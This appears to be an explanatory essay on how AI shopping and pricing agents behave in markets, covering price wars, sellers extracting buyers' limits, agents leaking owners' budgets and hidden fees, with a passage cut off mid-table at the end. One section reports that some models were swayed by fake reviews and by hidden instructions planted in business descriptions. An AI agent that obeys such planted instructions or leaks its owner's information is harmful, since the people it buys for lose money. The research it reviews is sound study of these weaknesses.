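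Markets were less stable when buyers compared more firms. When buyers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had instructions never to sell below cost. The failures under that instruction suggest that price wars are not the whole explanation. Each firm started with $500, paid $2 a day in overheads and, on the paper's profit formula, also lost 5% of its cash each day to a tax. A firm with no customers would therefore run out of money in about 51 days without ever selling at a loss. If every buyer goes to the cheapest firm, the other four may fail this way, though real shops have cheaper ways to survive a slow month.

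Training helped more than instructions did. The researchers trained a small model to keep the market healthy, and when it ran some of the firms, 68% of their untrained competitors survived, compared with none before. The price in the stable market settled at about $2, twice the product's $1 cost, whereas buyers pay more than three times the cost after the market collapses.

Markets can also go wrong when prices barely move. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents, some of which owned businesses and could set their prices. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, the businesses' revenue rose 4.62 times, but the owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of their 3,981 menu items. Wages also stayed flat. The owners' price response corresponds to a k of almost zero in the hotel example.

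Owners used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues say the simulation's design makes prices sticky, and they can't separate that effect from the agents' own reluctance to change prices. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they compared, including how wealth was distributed, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect. Bankruptcies also depended on which model ran the firms. The results depend so much on the model that it is hard to say how AI agents in general would affect a market.

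### What would steady the price

The hotel example makes it possible to compare remedies, starting with the unstable case where b is 220.

The chain can change its price more slowly. If it halves k to 0.005, kb falls to 1.1, and a $10 error shrinks to $1 in a single night. But the chain doesn't know b in advance. To be safe against agents with a b of 920, it would need a k of about 0.002. At that k, with ordinary guests whose b is 50, a wrong price would take 22 nights to lose 90% of its error. Changing prices slowly also shrinks the cycle caused by shared triggers but doesn't end it. With k at 0.001, the price would still vary by about $3 around $95.

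Random timing helps if agents look at the current price when their turn comes. Suppose each agent checks on a random half of nights and otherwise repeats its last choice, as a standing order would. The limit on kb then rises from 2 to 6, and the price settles easily at a b of 220. A random delay between deciding and buying is much less useful. If half the agents act at once and half act a night late on the old price, the limit stays at 2. If the delays are spread evenly over three nights, it falls to 1.5, because the seller is reacting to outdated decisions. Delays shorter than the time between price changes don't affect the price, though they spread the load on a website or a power grid.

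When agents have different trigger prices, demand changes gradually with price instead of jumping. If the 3,000 agents' triggers are spread evenly from $80 to $110, they add 100 rooms per dollar to the ordinary guests' 50, so b is 150 and the price settles at $100. To keep b below 200, the triggers must span more than $20.

The chain could also limit how far the price moves in a night. With b at 220 and a limit of $5, a price that starts at $107 avoids wild swings but ends up alternating between $97.60 and $102.60, because the limit doesn't remove the cause of the instability.

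Finally, the chain could sell in batches. It would collect booking requests all day, each stating the most the guest will pay, and in the evening set a single price that fills the rooms. It would no longer have to correct yesterday's error, so k would no longer matter. With the shared trigger, the price is $95, the 9,250 ordinary guests get rooms, and a lottery gives the last 750 to some of the 3,000 agents. But everyone has to wait until evening for an answer and tell the seller their limit.

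| Remedy | What it changes | Result for the hotel chain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower price changes | Lowers k | Settles if k is below 0.009 at a b of 220 | Slow to follow real changes in demand |
| Random checking times | Raises the limit on kb | Settles at a b of 220 | Agents miss some cheap nights |
| Varied triggers | Lowers b around the trigger | Settles if triggers span more than $20 | Someone has to vary them |
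| Price limits | Caps each correction | Small swings that never end | Wrong prices last longer |
| Batch sales | Removes the correction | Finds the right price each night | Buyers wait and reveal their limits |

Sellers have a reason to slow down without being forced. The chain earns $1 million a night at $100, but in the unstable case it earns $880,000 on night 2 and about $782,000 on night 3. The buyers' remedies are harder to bring about, because an agent that skips a night may miss the cheap room its owner wanted, whereas a car owner who is asleep loses nothing from a ten-minute delay in charging. No owner would choose to skip nights on their own, so the company that runs the agents would have to build in the skipping, or a regulator would have to require it, as Britain required the delay for car chargers.

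## Can a seller's algorithm take advantage of a buying agent?

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a pair of boots as soon as the price falls to $120, and the shop would have sold them for $90. If the shop's software has access to this limit and can show the shopper a separate price, the shop can charge $120 and keep $30 that the shopper would otherwise have saved.

### How a limit leaks

The shop can collect the $30 without knowing the limit. It shows the agent a price of $150 and lowers it a dollar at a time, and an agent that simply buys when the price reaches its limit buys at $120. This takes half an hour if the agent checks every minute, compared with a month for a person who looks once a day.

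A shop can learn an agent's price limit for a regularly bought product from the offers the agent refuses. Say the agent orders contact lenses every month and the shop guesses that the limit is between $64 and $192. Each month, the shop offers the price in the middle of the remaining range. The agent refuses $128, accepts $96, $112 and $120, and refuses $124, $122 and $121. After seven offers, the shop knows the limit to within a dollar and can charge $120 from then on.

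Replacing the limit with a yearly budget may not hide much from the seller. *Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer* (2021) studies a seller that holds each test price for many sales in a row. If the buyer always responds in the best way to the current price, the revenue the seller loses by not knowing the best price from the start grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of sales.

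Both tricks need a personal price, and the second also needs a way to connect one visit with the next. An agent can make that harder by browsing without an account, or through a service that many shoppers share. It can also treat $120 as a ceiling, not a signal to buy. Before paying, it would check rivals' prices and the shop's price last week, and wait if the price were still falling. A company that runs many agents could compare the prices its customers pay and notice that others got the boots for $90. None of this helps much when only one shop sells the product and the agent's owner needs it today.

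### What an agent gives away by talking

Some agents negotiate instead of waiting for a price, and the simplest way to find their limit is to ask. In one test from the benchmark *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a used car listed at $15,000 with a secret minimum of $12,000, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price it would take.

An agent that never answers such a question can still reveal the limit by how it bargains. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studies agents that start low and move towards their limit on a schedule:

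offer in round t = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t/T)^α

Here T is the number of rounds and α controls how quickly the offers rise. With a limit of $120, a starting point of $60, ten rounds and an α of 1, the agent offers $66 and then $72. After these two offers, a seller who knows the schedule can calculate the limit by multiplying the $6 step by ten and adding $60.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which buyers had budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Machine-learning programs that saw only the bargaining estimated the buyer's budget to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would come that close about 10% of the time. When the agents added random amounts to their offers, mostly in the early rounds, the programs' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97% to 90%.

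These results overstate how well the defence works, because the programs had trained on agents that didn't randomise, and a real seller would retrain. The paper also counts a final price close to the budget as a success, although a buyer wants a lower price. The agents hid their limits better but paid slightly more, with the agreed price rising from 89% of the budget to 91%.

A buying agent may reveal more about what its owner would pay when it is given a description of the owner than when it is given a budget. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 buy headphones from a seller run by the same model. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer had a secret budget, set at one of six amounts between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had only a description of its owner, such as a graduate student who has to watch every dollar or an audiophile who has spent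 thousands on equipment. The researchers had matched each description to one of the six amounts. Another copy of the model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

| What the agent knew about its owner | Rise in the estimate for each extra $100 of willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| A description | $100 |
| A description with no words about money | $85 |
| A description, with personal details cut from the transcript afterwards | $93 |
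| A secret budget | $21 |

Even without personal details, the agents' questions revealed information about their owners. An agent shopping for the student raised concerns about a $40 difference between two models, and one shopping for the audiophile asked about driver impedance. The estimates were rough, with an average error of $48 for descriptions, but a seller needs only a rough estimate to decide which customers get a discount. Alavi and Nozari tested only one AI model, and the sellers in their experiment didn't use the estimates to set prices.

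Telling the agent to be discreet doesn't solve this, because it still reveals its owner's budget by shopping the way its owner would. The paper suggests putting an anonymous intermediary between buyer and seller, changing the description from one purchase to the next, or pooling many shoppers' requests, all of which make the agent's choices less personal. A secret budget is less likely to come out in conversation, but a shop can still find it by trying different prices.

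### An agent that learns from its own record

An agent that buys the same thing many times can learn from experience which offers are worth taking. Such software often aims for "no regret", which means that over a long run it does about as well as the best single choice it could have stuck to throughout. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that with several standard learning rules, no regret is not good protection for the buyer.

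In their example, with the amounts scaled up, an agent can buy an hour of computing time in each of 1,200 hours. An hour is worth $25 to the agent's owner half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time, and the seller can't tell which value applies. A constant price of $25, $50 or $100 earns the seller an average of $25 an hour, or $30,000 in total.

Now the seller gives the time away for the first 600 hours and charges $100 for the rest. The agent keeps a running total of its gains and losses for each kind of hour and buys as long as buying has paid off so far.

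| Value of the hour | Gain per purchase while it is free | Loss per purchase at $100 | When the agent stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | $75 | After hour 800 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | Never |
| $100 | $100 | $0 | Never |

From hour 600 to hour 800 the agent buys every hour, which brings in $20,000. In the last 400 hours it buys half the time, which brings in another $20,000. The seller earns $40,000 in total, a third more than from a constant price. In the $50 hours, the agent loses everything it gained during the free period. It still has no regret, because its net gain is zero, the same as if it had never bought.

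The seller can offer more options and time their cheap and expensive phases to take nearly all of the $60,000 that the computing time is worth. This works against any rule that almost always picks the option with the best record so far, including widely used ones such as Exp3 and multiplicative weights.

Refusing to pay more than an hour's value only partly protects the agent. The seller can offer time at $50 from the start and add a $25 option after 400 hours. In the hours worth $100, the agent keeps paying $50 because the $50 option has had longer to build up a good record. The seller earns $35,000.

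In the $50 hours, the agent would have been $5,000 better off if it had stopped at hour 800, as it did in the $25 hours. Braverman and colleagues construct a better rule, which also compares the agent's results with what it would have earned by acting as though the product were worth less to it. A seller facing an agent that uses this rule can't earn more than the best constant price would bring in, apart from a small amount while the agent learns.

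These schemes assume a single seller who knows which type of rule the agent follows. If a rival charged $30 throughout, the same arithmetic shows that the agent would leave for the rival around hour 857. The seller would then earn about $23,000 from the first scheme, less than from charging $25 all along. The danger is therefore greatest when an agent has one supplier and judges it by its whole history, as it might with a service that starts with a long free trial.

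### Should owners tell their agents the truth?

If a seller may learn what a buying agent knows, the agent's owner has a reason to give the agent false information. Suppose the lowest price the boot shop will accept is $90 half the time and $110 the other half. The shop normally charges that lowest price, but if it discovers the agent's limit, it charges the limit. The owner can tell the agent the true limit of $120 or claim that it is $95.

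| | Average consumer surplus if the shop doesn't find the limit | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| True limit, $120 | $20 | $0 |
| Stated limit, $95 | $15 | $12.50 |

Understating the limit is better if the shop has more than about a 29% chance of finding it, but the owner then goes without boots whenever the shop won't sell for less than $110.

Owners can also gain by exaggerating to their agents how much an item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated software agents bidding repeatedly in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In theory, people who bid for themselves in such an auction should bid what the item is worth to them. But when one owner valued the item at $100 and the other at $50, the winner paid only about $27 on average. The losing agent earned nothing whatever it bid,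 so it did not learn to bid the full $50.

An owner who values an item at $40 and competes with one who values it at $50 will always lose by telling their agent the truth. If the first owner instead says the item is worth $100, they win every time, pay about $27 and gain $13. In first-price auctions, however, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found that owners do best by telling the truth.

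When owners all mislead their own agents, they can all end up worse off. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. If one firm tells its agent that its costs are lower than they are, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm's profit rises by an eighth. If both firms do this, each earns 28% less profit than if both had reported their true costs. In another of the paper's examples, the same kind of manipulation leaves both sides better off, so there is no general advice for owners.

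### Two honest estimates and no sale

Sales can also fail when nobody misleads anybody. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value by its own estimate, m_S. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ by its estimate, m_B. They can trade only if

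(1 − η) m_S ≤ (1 − σ) m_B

Suppose both shares are 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at $110 and offers a price of $88. The buyer's agent estimates it at $100 and won't pay more than $80, so there is no sale, even though both follow the same fairness rule. If the product cost the seller $50, both sides have missed a worthwhile deal. With equal shares, a sale fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's, which happens half the time if either estimate is equally likely to be higher.

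If the buyer's agent suspects that the seller broke its promise, the seller could supply proof that its software applied the 20% rule, or proof of the estimate it started from. They reach a sale only if the seller supplies certain kinds of proof or either side changes what it demands.

| What changes | Offer | Most the buyer's agent will pay | Sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $88 | $80 | No |
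| Seller proves it followed the rule | $88 | $80 | No |
| Seller proves its estimate, and the buyer's rises to $105 | $88 | $84 | No |
| Seller proves its estimate, and the buyer's rises to $110 | $88 | $88 | Yes |
| Buyer accepts a share of 10% | $88 | $90 | Yes |
| Seller promises a share of 30% | $77 | $80 | Yes |

Proof of the rule shows that the seller didn't cheat, but the two agents still disagree about the value. Proof of the estimate helps only if it convinces the buyer's agent, and a high estimate hurts the buyer by also justifying a high price. Neither kind of proof shows that the product is worth $110 to the person who will use it.

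Proof of the rule matters more when owners choose their agents' instructions. In one of Xie's numerical examples, without proof, the seller leaves its software free to charge high prices, and the buyer protects itself by demanding a 25% share. With proof, the seller restricts its software, the buyer asks for only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. The numbers are invented to show that this can happen, but the example suggests that sellers who exploit agents will face stricter agents and lose sales.

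### What sways an AI shopper

A seller can take advantage of an agent that chooses badly without estimating anyone's willingness to pay. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI customers order meals or hire contractors from AI businesses. The customers accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, choosing the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first offer in some settings.

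If a buying agent takes the first acceptable offer, a seller can profit by answering quickly and charging more. In Greenwald and Kephart's terms, such an agent is a random buyer, even if it could have compared many sellers.

The newer models in the study weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant to manipulation and was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in business descriptions, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their money to businesses that used these tactics. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst for first-offer bias. Consumer surplus also fell more with some newer models when the number of search results rose from three to 100. It fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

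Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a sales phrase is worth in money. In tests with headphones and coffee machines, they showed models two products with the same price and ratings, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of the six added sentences led the models to choose that product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest sentence, a seller could charge about $21 more for $100 headphones and still be chosen half the time.

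Some of these sentences may be useful information, since a product "chosen by over 10,000 customers" could well be better if the claim is true. Saying that nine out of ten buyers keep a product, instead of saying that one in ten returns it, earned one of the largest premiums. This is clearer evidence of a weakness, because the two sentences state the same fact. The models also had to pick one of the two products, whereas a real agent could keep looking.

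Buecheler and colleagues ran the full set of tests only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the figures may overstate what sellers could get from current agents. They also tested Jev, which outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. Jev resisted most of the sentences but not the strongest claims of popularity.

### When the marketplace and the sellers both learn

In Affonso's simulation, marketplaces and sellers learned separately to exploit such biases, and the marketplace mattered most. Six sellers of differing quality chose how much to embellish their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence, and the marketplace chose how to rank them. The buyer was a formula with biases matched to those measured in real models, so the results can't show how a live agent would adapt.

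| Who learned | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When the marketplace ranked by quality, embellishment helped buyers slightly, because the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on it. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6% when the marketplace learned to sell the top positions. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, embellishment helped buyers even when bids made up two thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when bids alone decided the ranking.

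The bias towards certain positions in the list caused most of the harm, cutting consumer surplus by 29.4% on its own. This suggests some simple defences. An agent could shuffle a list before comparing the products, repeat the comparison in several orders, and wait a set time for offers before choosing one. Shuffling wouldn't help if the marketplace left the best products off the list.

### Prices set for one person

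Dubé and Misra (2023) ran a field experiment on personalised pricing with human customers. According to Xie, they estimated that personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut total consumer surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of customers were charged less.

These results are compatible because the people who pay more can each lose a lot, while those who pay less each gain little. Suppose a shop has ten customers and a product that costs nothing to make. The most profitable single price is $120, which five customers pay. The shop then estimates the most each person would pay and charges them slightly less.

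| Customers | Willingness to pay | Personalised price | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $180 | Pays $60 more |
| 3 | $120 | $115 | Pays $5 less |
| 5 | $50 | $45 | Can now afford it, and gains $5 |

Eight of the ten see a lower price, and all ten now buy. Revenue rises from $600 to $930, but total consumer surplus falls from $160 to $80.

An agent could hide the signals the shop relies on, such as browsing history and location. If the shop charges unknown visitors $120, a customer who would pay $200 saves $60 by hiding. But the other eight do better by showing who they are. If they all do, the only unknown visitors are the two who would pay $200, so the shop can charge unknown visitors $200. Hiding works only if plenty of ordinary customers do it too, for example because their agents hide everything by default. The agent would also have to ask questions that don't reflect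 its owner, which the headphone experiment suggests is difficult.

Faking the signals works better for one person than for many. If one of the two richest customers poses as one of the poorest, the shop still earns the most by charging that group $45, since six sales at that price bring in $270 and one sale at $200 brings in $200. If both pose, seven sales at $45 bring in $315, but two at $200 bring in $400. Once the shop noticed, it would drop the low price, and the five customers who can pay only $50 would go without.

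An agent can also choose when to buy. Waiting gives its owner time to learn more about the product, but the seller also learns more about the owner. *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing* (Dong, Miehling and Langbort, 2020) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, like deciding when to exercise a stock option. The researchers trained an algorithm on 500 simulated shopping trips to estimate the value of waiting at each of 25 steps. The algorithm buys when buying now is worth more than waiting.

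In 1,000 further simulations, the algorithm's average payoff was about 0.30, compared with 0.23 for a shopper who buys at the first price that looks worthwhile. The algorithm bought 685 times and the shopper 825 times. The payoff measure penalises uncertainty, and most of the improvement seems to have come from knowing more about the product rather than from lower prices, so even a well-timed purchase did little to offset what the seller had learned. The method also assumes that the seller commits to its pricing rule in advance, and Dong and colleagues expect it to help less against sellers whose software accounts for strategic buyers.

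## Who keeps the savings, and do people without an agent pay for them?

When a customer's agent avoids a charge, the seller loses revenue and may try to recover it from all its customers, including those who have no agent and still pay the charge. Economists described this transfer long before buying agents existed, in markets where attentive customers can avoid fees.

### How avoiding a fee can raise other people's bills

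Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, describe a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests choose a hotel by its room rate and then spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the room rate down to $80, where the hotel just covers its costs, and each guest pays $100 in total.

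Now suppose some guests have agents that help them avoid all the extras, for example by finding free parking. The hotel can't tell who these guests are, so it charges everyone the same room rate. To cover its costs, it has to add $2 to the rate for every 10 guests in 100 who avoid the extras.

| Guests with agents | Room rate | Total paid with an agent | Total paid without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 | | $100 |
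| 10% | $82 | $82 | $102 |
| 50% | $90 | $90 | $110 |
| 90% | $98 | $98 | $118 |

The first people to get agents save $18 each. By the time 90% of guests have them, each user saves $2 and the remaining guests pay $18 more than they used to. The hotel makes no profit in any row, so the savings come entirely from the other guests.

Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, give the general rule for the advertised price P:

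P = C − α(1 − σ)(p̄ − c)

Here C is the cost of the main product and σ is the share of customers who avoid the fee. The other customers incur the fee α times on average, and each time they pay p̄ and cost the seller c. In the hotel example, C is 100, α is 1, p̄ is 20 and c is 0.

Armstrong and Vickers developed the model for British bank accounts, which were free for customers who stayed in credit. In 2006, charges for going overdrawn without permission brought in more than 30% of the banks' revenue from these accounts, although more than three quarters of accounts incurred none. About 1.4 million customers paid over £500 each that year, and they were probably poorer on average than the customers who banked for free. Agents could similarly lead poorer people to subsidise better-off ones if better-off people get them first.

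A rival hotel has little reason to expose the practice by advertising a $100 room with free extras, because a guest who learns about the extras from the ad can do better by booking the $80 room and avoiding them. Even if that takes $10 worth of trouble, the guest is $10 better off. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing," in which teaching customers about a hidden fee makes them less profitable without winning their business. A company that sells buying agents doesn't have this problem, since helping people avoid fees is part of what it sells.

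The $20 fee can still disappear if enough people avoid it. If avoiding the extras takes $10 worth of trouble, a hotel could charge $10 for them, and even guests who know how to avoid them would pay. This earns the hotel more than charging unaware guests $20 once more than half of guests avoid the higher fee. The room rate is then $90 and everyone pays $100 again. But if an agent reduces the trouble to $1, then by the same calculation, hotels keep the $20 fee until 95% of guests avoid it. Agents that make fees almost effortless to avoid could therefore keep those fees in place for longer.

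The transfer also requires that sellers had been passing the fee revenue on to customers through lower prices. Suppose an account costs a bank $5 to run, the average unaware customer pays $20 in fees, and the bank can't advertise a price below zero. The account is free, and the bank earns $15 on each of these customers. If half of all customers get agents and avoid the fees, the bank still earns $5 per customer on average and has no need to raise the price. Customers with agents save at the bank's expense, and the price rises only once more than three quarters of customers avoid the fees.

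### Fees that nobody can avoid

Some fees are compulsory but appear only late in the purchase, a practice known as drip pricing. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, everyone pays such a fee and competition lowers the advertised price by the same amount, so no buyer subsidises another. The harm is that offers become harder to compare. In a field experiment on the ticket resale site StubHub, described in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, people who saw the fees from the start bought fewer and lower-quality tickets. The change in quality explained at least 28% of the resulting fall in revenue.

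*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites an experiment that tested a shopping tool against fees revealed at the end of a purchase. The researchers gave 1,608 people $15 each to buy real gift cards in an online marketplace, and varied how much of the price appeared at the start rather than the end. The late-revealed fees raised the average price paid for identical cards by up to 13%, with the effect levelling off at about 10%.

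Randomly chosen participants had an assistant that pointed out a cheaper offer for the same card and linked to it. The assistant made overpaying 63% less common. It also reduced the amount overpaid so much that sellers would have earned more by showing the full price upfront.

A hotel guest who avoids the extras still books the same room, but the shopping tool sends the sale to another seller. A seller that loses sales because of a fee added late in the purchase has a reason to drop it, which would also help shoppers without the tool. The experiment couldn't show whether sellers would do this because the researchers set the prices.

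### A car-rental market with assistants for half the renters

Huang and Xiao tested the warning about avoidable fees in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each renter had a day of appointments and errands, and anyone who didn't get a car paid $120 for taxis.

The sellers advertised cars for about $70 a day, although each rental cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees in a contract of 20 clauses. The first, of up to $15, applied if the renter brought the car back with the tank less than seven-eighths full. Only the renter could avoid it, by spending an hour refuelling. The second, of up to $12, was for an add-on that came with the rental unless the renter, or an assistant acting for them, cancelled it online before a deadline.

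The sellers used a pricing program that recommended a daily rate and fees. They could change both, move the fees to a less visible part of the contract, or make cancelling harder. They couldn't see who had an assistant.

Each simulated market ran for eight periods without assistants. The researchers then copied it and ran the copies for 24 more periods. The copies differed in whether half the renters or none got an assistant, and in whether the sellers could react or had their terms frozen. Since the copies had the same renters and the same random events, the researchers could separate the effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' reactions. Twenty renters had no assistant in any copy, and their spending shows what happened to people without one.

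Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao forecast the results using a simpler version in which renters and sellers followed fixed rules. The table compares their forecast with the average of 30 markets over the last eight periods.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving with an assistant, per renter per day | $5.6 | $8.7 |
| Rise in the advertised daily rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
| Lost fee revenue that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% |
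| Extra cost without an assistant, per renter per day | $3.6 | $0.4 |

People with assistants saved $13.7 a day when sellers' pricing algorithms were held fixed and $8.7 when sellers reacted, so the reaction took back about a third of the gain. Of the $8.7, $5.0 came from lower bills and $3.7 from always getting a car. Without assistants, these renters ended about 15% of their days without a car, often because they used up their free hours before finishing a booking. Sellers can't easily take back the $3.7 by changing their prices.

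People without an assistant paid an extra $0.4, with a margin of error of ±$0.9, so the true difference could easily be zero. In the first ten markets alone, they paid an extra $1.7 (±$1.6), which suggested a real burden, but in the next twenty they saved $0.3, well within the noise.

Renters without assistants paid a higher daily rate, but sellers cut their fees and sometimes dropped them, so the share of these renters' rentals in which they paid for the add-on fell by 30 percentage points. At the maximum fee of $12, that saves an average of $3.60 per rental, which offsets most of the $4.4 rise in the rate. In the hotel example, by contrast, the fee stays the same however many people avoid it.

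### Why the sellers' behavior decided the result

Huang and Xiao also ran versions of the market with different sellers and renters. People without assistants tended to lose where they had been paying high fees before the assistants arrived, and to gain where fees had been low.

In the fixed-rule market behind the forecast, where fees were high, people without assistants had been paying $12.7 a day in fees and ended up paying $3.6 more in total. In another version, language-model sellers dealt with simple programmed renters that never read the contract. Fees were $14.6 a day, the renters paid $5.6 more, and the sellers obstructed cancellation at half of their sites. In three versions where sellers stayed close to the pricing program's advice, fees were only $2 to $6 a day, and people without assistants saved between $2.6 and $4.7. Only the $3.6 increase and the $4.7 saving are clearly distinguishable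 from noise.

The most convincing comparison kept the same renters and assistants and changed only the language model that ran the sellers. The new sellers charged no fees in 87% of cases, never obstructed cancellation and barely changed their daily rates.

In six markets, the researchers announced that the pricing program would set the fees. The share of cases in which sellers charged no fees then rose from 19% to 89%. The program based its advice on the fees renters actually paid, so it stopped recommending charges that many of them avoided. Over the whole run, the benefit of having an assistant fell from $10.4 to $5.1 a day, largely because few fees were left to avoid. People without assistants seemed to gain, but the change could have been due to chance.

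A seller can also keep the fee by making it hard to cancel. Renters with an assistant cancelled the add-on in time in 97% of rentals, compared with 36% for renters without one. When the seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate for assisted renters fell to 13%, because the assistant could only cancel online and renters had to call themselves.

Few sellers obstructed cancellation, because doing so disqualified them from a badge that certified clear terms. The badge also required sellers to list both fees openly, and on average 5.6 of the six sellers had it. Renters choosing for themselves valued the badge at about $6.50, compared with only about $2 for assistants. Sellers would therefore lose less by requiring a phone call to cancel if assistants made more of the choices.

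Huang and Xiao warn that their simulated renters were not much like people. The renters read some of the contract on 82.5% of days, while field studies find that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open such terms. Because of this gap, the model failed their screening test, and they limit their conclusions to customers who read but don't act. Real customers may be less well protected than the main result suggests, since the market with programmed renters who never read was one of the worst for people without assistants.

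The researchers also doubt that people would fail to book a car as often as the language models did, which matters because bookings account for over 40% of the remaining saving. Prices were still moving by about $2 a period at the end, so the market hadn't settled. The tests covered only a few families of language models.

Evidence from real markets is closer to the main result than to the hotel example. Huang and Xiao cite a study of US credit cards, which found that when regulation limited fees, companies recovered at most part of the lost revenue by raising their more visible prices.

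### A more accurate buyer can face higher prices

Sellers can also take back an agent's savings by choosing prices and wording that exploit its mistakes. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, studied two sellers of a subscription with monthly charges, usage allowances, credits and a setup fee. Each seller could add a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and describe the terms directly, with the clauses in a different order, or in annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer had to convert. The choice of description did not change the total payment.

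That makes nine options for each seller and 81 combinations. Ning tested every combination in 48 made-up situations, showing the two offers in both orders. The buyer was a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which was given the value of each service to it and could decline both.

Ning compared two ways of helping the model. With the calculator, the model turned each contract into an arithmetic expression, and ordinary software calculated the totals and picked the better offer. With disclosure, the model received the correct totals and chose between the offers itself. Money amounts below are in the simulation's own units.

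| | Calculator | Disclosed totals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best available option | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| Consumer surplus, averaged over all 81 combinations | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| Consumer surplus once sellers choose | 32.9 | 53.1 |
| Sellers' combined profit once they choose | 49.4 | 34.9 |

The calculator does better when every combination of prices and wording counts equally. For the last two rows, Ning used the buyer's choices to calculate what each option would earn a seller. Ning then looked for patterns of seller behavior that neither seller would gain by changing alone, and took the one worst for consumers. Both sellers add a markup of 4 when they face the calculator and no markup when the buyer has the correct totals.

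A price cut raises a seller's profit only if the buyer notices it. When the rival's markup was 4, a seller's cut in its own markup from 4 to 0 lowered its profit from 28.2 to 20.4 if it faced the calculator, but raised its profit from 31.9 to 34.2 if the buyer had the correct totals.

In one case, the true totals were 166.8 and 288, for services worth 288 and 348. The model left some charges out of its expressions and got 129 and 162. The software compared the offers correctly using those wrong totals and picked the second, more expensive seller, which left a surplus of 60 instead of 121.2.

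Disclosure raised consumer surplus by 20.1. About 14.5 of this came out of the sellers' profits, and the rest was a gain for the market as a whole. The buyer with disclosure still accepted an offer worth less than its price in about a quarter of its decisions, but sellers couldn't profit from those mistakes by charging more.

The reversal is less certain than the accuracy figures. When Ning worked out the sellers' behavior from 32 situations and tested it on the other 16, disclosure was ahead by 25.5, with an interval from 10.7 to 42.1. But when Ning resampled the 48 situations and let the sellers choose again each time, the difference ranged from −13.3 to 33.8. Ning also used only one small model, limited sellers to three markups, and provided totals that were free and always correct. Any cost of checking those totals would reduce the benefit.

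Every buyer in Ning's market uses the same method, so the study shows how buyers and sellers divide the gains, not how people with and without agents do.

### When one price links everybody

People without agents can lose even when there are no hidden fees. Delaprez and Hortaçsu (2026), in *The Welfare Impact of Large Language Models*, compared people's restaurant purchases with those ChatGPT would make, using data from around the time menu labelling laws took effect. Letting ChatGPT choose would cut calorie intake by up to 18%. In their model of the market, people who delegate gain substantially, those who choose for themselves lose slightly, and restaurants' profits rise.

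The losses come from how the market adjusts. Dishes that ChatGPT rarely picks stop selling and disappear from menus, leaving less choice for people who liked them, and the market becomes more concentrated. Huang and Xiao add that sellers in this model charge everyone the same price, so price changes caused by people who delegate also affect those who don't.

A single price for all buyers can also help people without agents. In Greenwald and Kephart's market, when sellers set prices by the game-theoretic rule, buyers who pick a seller at random pay less as more of the other buyers compare prices. Armstrong and Vickers likewise explain that well-informed customers help everyone when they push down a price that all customers pay, but can hurt the others when they avoid a fee that the others still pay.

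If sellers could tell the two groups apart and charge them different prices, both effects would disappear. The table shows the hotel example when half the guests have agents, and Greenwald and Kephart's market when 75% of buyers compare prices.

| Market | Buyer | One price for everyone | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|---|
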